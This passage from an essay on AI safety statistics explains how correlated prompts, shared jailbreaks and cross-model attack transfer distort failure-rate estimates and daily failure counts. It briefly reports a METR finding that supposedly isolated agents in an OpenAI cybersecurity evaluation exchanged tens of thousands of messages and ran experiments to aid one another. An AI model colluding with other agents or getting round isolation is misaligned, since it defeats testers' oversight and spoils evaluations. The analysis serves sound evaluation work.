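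SE = √(SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If questions in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. But when no trial fails, every score equals the average and the formula gives an error of zero. It is also unreliable for small numbers of clusters. *GYROval* (2026) notes that clustered errors then tend to be too small, and puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters.

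In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) avoids this problem by estimating ρ from other data before the test. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many variants of each template. For a small maths model, the correlation within templates was about 0.74. When Qiu drew one problem from each of 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time in the first design and only 51% in the second.

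Coding tasks were much less correlated. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from 12 software projects, and the correlation within a project was only about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much evidence as 26 tasks chosen at random. Much of this correlation arose because some projects have harder tasks than others.

Qiu then widened the intervals using the ρ from the other data. For single attempts, this restored their coverage to 93% to 98% on the concentrated designs. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Attack success rates over repeated attempts are the same kind of statistic, so a simple design-effect correction may be too small for them as well.

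Other benchmarks have correlations at least as high as those of the maths problems. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, about 45 questions come from each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule averages 0.90 over 30 models. Several thousand questions therefore provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes an evaluation set with 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. If each sentence counted as one trial, a run without failures would give an upper bound of 28% on the failure rate.

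Grading the same reply repeatedly also adds little information, because a judge that misses a harmful reply once will probably miss it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds, on one benchmark, that ten ratings of the same item by the same model carry about as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Correlation doesn't always matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two models. Allowing for correlation within prompts barely changed the errors, because few prompts recurred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports many repeated prompts on the same website. The findings may be compatible, since the second paper also counts prompts that are merely similar.

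None of these studies measured ρ for rare harmful replies. Qiu's correlations describe correct answers, which are common, and ρ for failures that occur on one demand in 1,000 could be higher or lower. Developers could publish much more of the data needed to estimate it. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, as an example. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce at least one such reply in five samples. But the card omits how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per reply or the correlation between replies to the same prompt. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found none that reported how outcomes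 depended on one another.

### When testers doubt independence

Testers may not know whether their trials are correlated, and Salako and Zhao include this doubt in the calculation. They describe a series of trials by two numbers: x, the probability that a trial fails, and λ, the probability that a trial fails if the previous one did. The trials are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is larger.

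For the overall failure rate to remain x, a trial that follows a success must fail with probability (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The probability of n trials without a failure is therefore

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1).

A system with a failure rate x of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 trials if they are independent, and a 22% chance if λ is 0.5. If λ is 1, every trial has the same outcome, so the chance is 99.9% however long the test is.

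Their conservative Bayesian method requires only a few beliefs from an assessor, such as the probability that the system has no faults. Many prior distributions fit those beliefs. The result is the lowest confidence in the required bound that any of these priors gives after the test.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, apply this to a nuclear reactor's protection system. The assessor is 70% sure that the software has no faults. If trials are independent, the worst case puts the other 30% on a failure rate just above the bound b. After n trials without a failure, confidence in the bound is

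0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − b)^n).

For 100,000 clean trials, this reaches 99% at b = 0.0037%.

Now suppose the assessor gives a probability of φ to positive correlation. The worst case is perfect correlation with a failure rate just above b, because such a system passes any test with probability 1 − b. Confidence becomes

0.7 / (0.7 + φ(1 − b) + (0.3 − φ)(1 − b)^n).

As n grows, the last term approaches zero but the middle one remains, so confidence can't rise much above 0.7/(0.7 + φ). With φ at 0.5%, the 99% bound after 100,000 clean trials is 0.0050% instead of 0.0037%. With φ at 5%, confidence never exceeds about 93%, so no number of clean trials is enough for a 99% claim.

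The result is worse if the assessor can't count on the software being free of faults. In their earlier paper, Salako and Zhao considered three assessors who were between 60% and 83% sure that a system met a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Each gave a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation. As clean trials accumulated, their conservative confidence rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. Any system with a positive failure rate and independent trials would eventually fail, so a long enough clean record becomes better evidence for perfect correlation than for a low failure rate. Doubts about negative correlation made almost no difference.

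When outcomes may be correlated, confidence in a target failure rate can eventually fall as a failure-free record grows, but a few failures can prevent this decline. In an example about self-driving cars, the target is one fatal event per 100 million miles. Perfect correlation is impossible if some miles end in a failure and others don't, so with enough further failure-free miles, confidence in the target can approach certainty. A record with failures can therefore give more confidence than a failure-free one. However, each failure makes the required test much longer, and an assessor who starts with a strong enough suspicion of correlation never gains any confidence.

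These are worst-case results, and they hold only if the assessor can't rule out perfect correlation. Salako and Zhao suggest that perfect correlation could arise because all the test inputs happen to be easy or because the grader misses failures. Testers of a chatbot could check for both by running the same prompts and grader on a model known to fail. The statistical model links each trial only to the one before it and assumes that the system doesn't change, so it doesn't describe variants of a prompt template scattered through a test.

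### The same average in larger bunches

Once a system is in use, correlation affects the pattern of failures. Suppose a service handles a million demands a day and fails on 0.1% of them. If the demands are independent, it has about 1,000 failures a day, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32.

Almost every day will have between 900 and 1,100 failures.

Now suppose that 2% of each day's demands are copies of one prompt, a different one each day. Somebody picks the prompt at random from ordinary use, and it either always fails or never does. On 999 days out of 1,000 the prompt works properly, and the remaining 980,000 demands produce about 980 failures. On the other day, all 20,000 copies fail as well, for a total of about 21,000. The expected number is still

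980 + 0.001 × 20,000 = 1,000,

but the standard deviation is now about 633, or 20 times as large. The service has a normal day almost every day and a disastrous one about every three years.

Whether this is worse depends on the harm. An operator with enough staff to correct 2,000 mistakes a day can keep up with independent failures, but would leave about 19,000 uncorrected on the bad day. If the first failure does all the damage, bunching reduces the risk, because 1,000 copies of one random prompt have only a 0.1% chance of causing any failure, compared with 63% for 1,000 independent demands.

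### Why sharing also raises the average

People share the jailbreaks that worked for them, and these prompts are much more likely than others to work again.

As before, let f(d) be the probability that the system fails on prompt d, and let p be its average. If a random prompt has just caused a failure, the probability that it does so again is the average of f² divided by the average of f. This can be written in terms of a correlation, where ρ now refers to two uses of the same prompt:

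E[f²]/E[f] = p + ρ(1 − p).

If every prompt is equally likely to cause a failure, ρ is zero, and a prompt that has caused one failure is no more likely than any other to cause another. When p is 0.1% and ρ is 0.1, a prompt that has caused one failure will cause another about 10% of the time, which is about 100 times the rate for a random prompt.

Suppose copies of such a prompt make up 2% of the million demands. They cause about 2,000 failures, which raises the total from 1,000 to about 3,000. The prompts that Hughes and colleagues resampled worked again about 20% of the time, and at that rate the total would be nearly 5,000. If the prompt always works, the copies cause 20,000 failures and the overall rate is 2.1%.

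Popular prompts have probably passed more than one such test. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied JailbreakChat, a website where people posted universal jailbreaks in 2023. Users voted prompts up or down based on whether they worked, and the most popular appeared near the top. A newcomer could therefore start with a prompt that many others had already tried.

### How far prompts spread

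A single shared prompt can make up several percent of a service's traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses WildChat-4.8M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. It counts a prompt as a template if at least 100 conversations begin with the same 500 characters. The 774 templates accounted for 39% of the conversations, and the ten most common made up more than 15%. One template, which asks for descriptions to use with an image generator, began 145,547 conversations, or 4.55%. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) also found one template in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations.

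Much of this reuse may not come from people sharing prompts. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), WildChat contains large families of nearly identical prompts from automated programs, such as bots that generate images or label data. For the operator, 100,000 requests from one bot are as correlated as 100,000 copies of a prompt sent by different people. But the bot's owner usually didn't choose the template to make the chatbot fail.

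Jailbreaks seem to be much rarer. Piet and colleagues searched about 19,700 WildChat prompts from 2023 and found 54 jailbreaks, about 0.3%. Their search could detect only jailbreaks that got a harmful reply from the model they used, so the true share may be higher. Still, a single jailbreak that made up 2% of traffic would be about seven times as common as all 54 combined. The example with 20,000 failures is therefore more plausible during a sudden craze, or when one person runs a script, than on an ordinary day.

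The website's votes don't show how often people used each prompt. Piet and colleagues simulated usage by assuming that half of the users choose prompts in proportion to their total votes and the other half in proportion to their recent gain in votes. Their dataset therefore shows which jailbreaks were popular and when, but its daily mix of prompts is a guess.

Sharing a jailbreak prompt widely makes it easier to notice and block. If 20,000 copies arrive evenly over a day and the operator blocks the prompt after three hours, 2,500 get through. Piet and colleagues found that a detector trained on the first month of their data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels kept the miss rate at about 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts. They assumed that attackers don't design prompts to evade the detector, so a determined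 group could get more jailbreaks past it.

### Failures that several systems have in common

An attack prompt that works on one model often works on others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition to attack AI agents. The researchers then ran the successful attacks on other models. The attacks worked best on their original targets, but many also worked on the other models, and the researchers warn of correlated failures across different AI systems.

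Suppose an operator uses a second model as a backup, so that harm occurs only if both models fail, and each fails on 0.1% of demands. If their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million. If half of the inputs that make one model fail also make the other fail, both fail on one demand in 2,000. The operator can't tell which case applies from separate certificates that each model fails on 0.1% of demands.

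Competitions may overstate how well attacks transfer between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. The ratio of successes to attempts stayed roughly constant in that competition, which is some evidence that shared knowledge did not build up rapidly. But competitors have less reason to share their methods than people on a public forum.

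AI agents can also share what they learn. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some agents risked spoiling their own results by running experiments to get information for the others.

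Parallel runs of this kind aren't independent trials. If 1,200 independent runs produce no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.25%. If the agents cooperate so closely that all 1,200 runs count as one trial, the bound is 95%. The right figure is probably between these, but a tester can't calculate it without knowing what the agents told each other. Kaur's rule of counting a whole attack campaign as one trial would also apply to a group of agents that pool their results.

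### Data that would settle the size of the effect

For tests, developers would need to record the template or author of every prompt, collect several replies to each prompt, and publish the outcomes by group. They could estimate ρ on an earlier or deliberately weakened model that fails more often. Qiu found that ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench were enough to predict the typical effect for 119 others, and that three were nearly as good. Nobody has yet shown that such predictions work for rare harmful replies.

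The most useful data on deployed systems are in the providers' logs. A provider could group nearly identical prompts and record, for each group that causes failures, how many accounts used it, how many copies arrived each hour, what share of those copies caused a failure, and how long the provider took to block it. The number of accounts would help distinguish prompts shared among people from prompts repeated by bots. Researchers could then replace the 2% of traffic and the 20% repeat success rate in the examples above with measured values.

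Daily failure totals alone could mislead an operator. For independent failures at a low rate, the variance of the daily count is about equal to its average, whereas in the example with one random prompt a day it is 400 times the average. But an operator who kept records for 90 days would have a 91% chance of seeing no bad day, and would then conclude that the failures were independent. Counting the copies of each prompt would reveal the danger much sooner.

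Measuring transfer requires researchers to run attacks developed against one model, unchanged, on models the attackers had never tried. Piet and colleagues say privacy restrictions prevented them from testing their detector directly on providers' traffic. Providers could avoid much of that problem by publishing counts for each group of prompts without the conversations.
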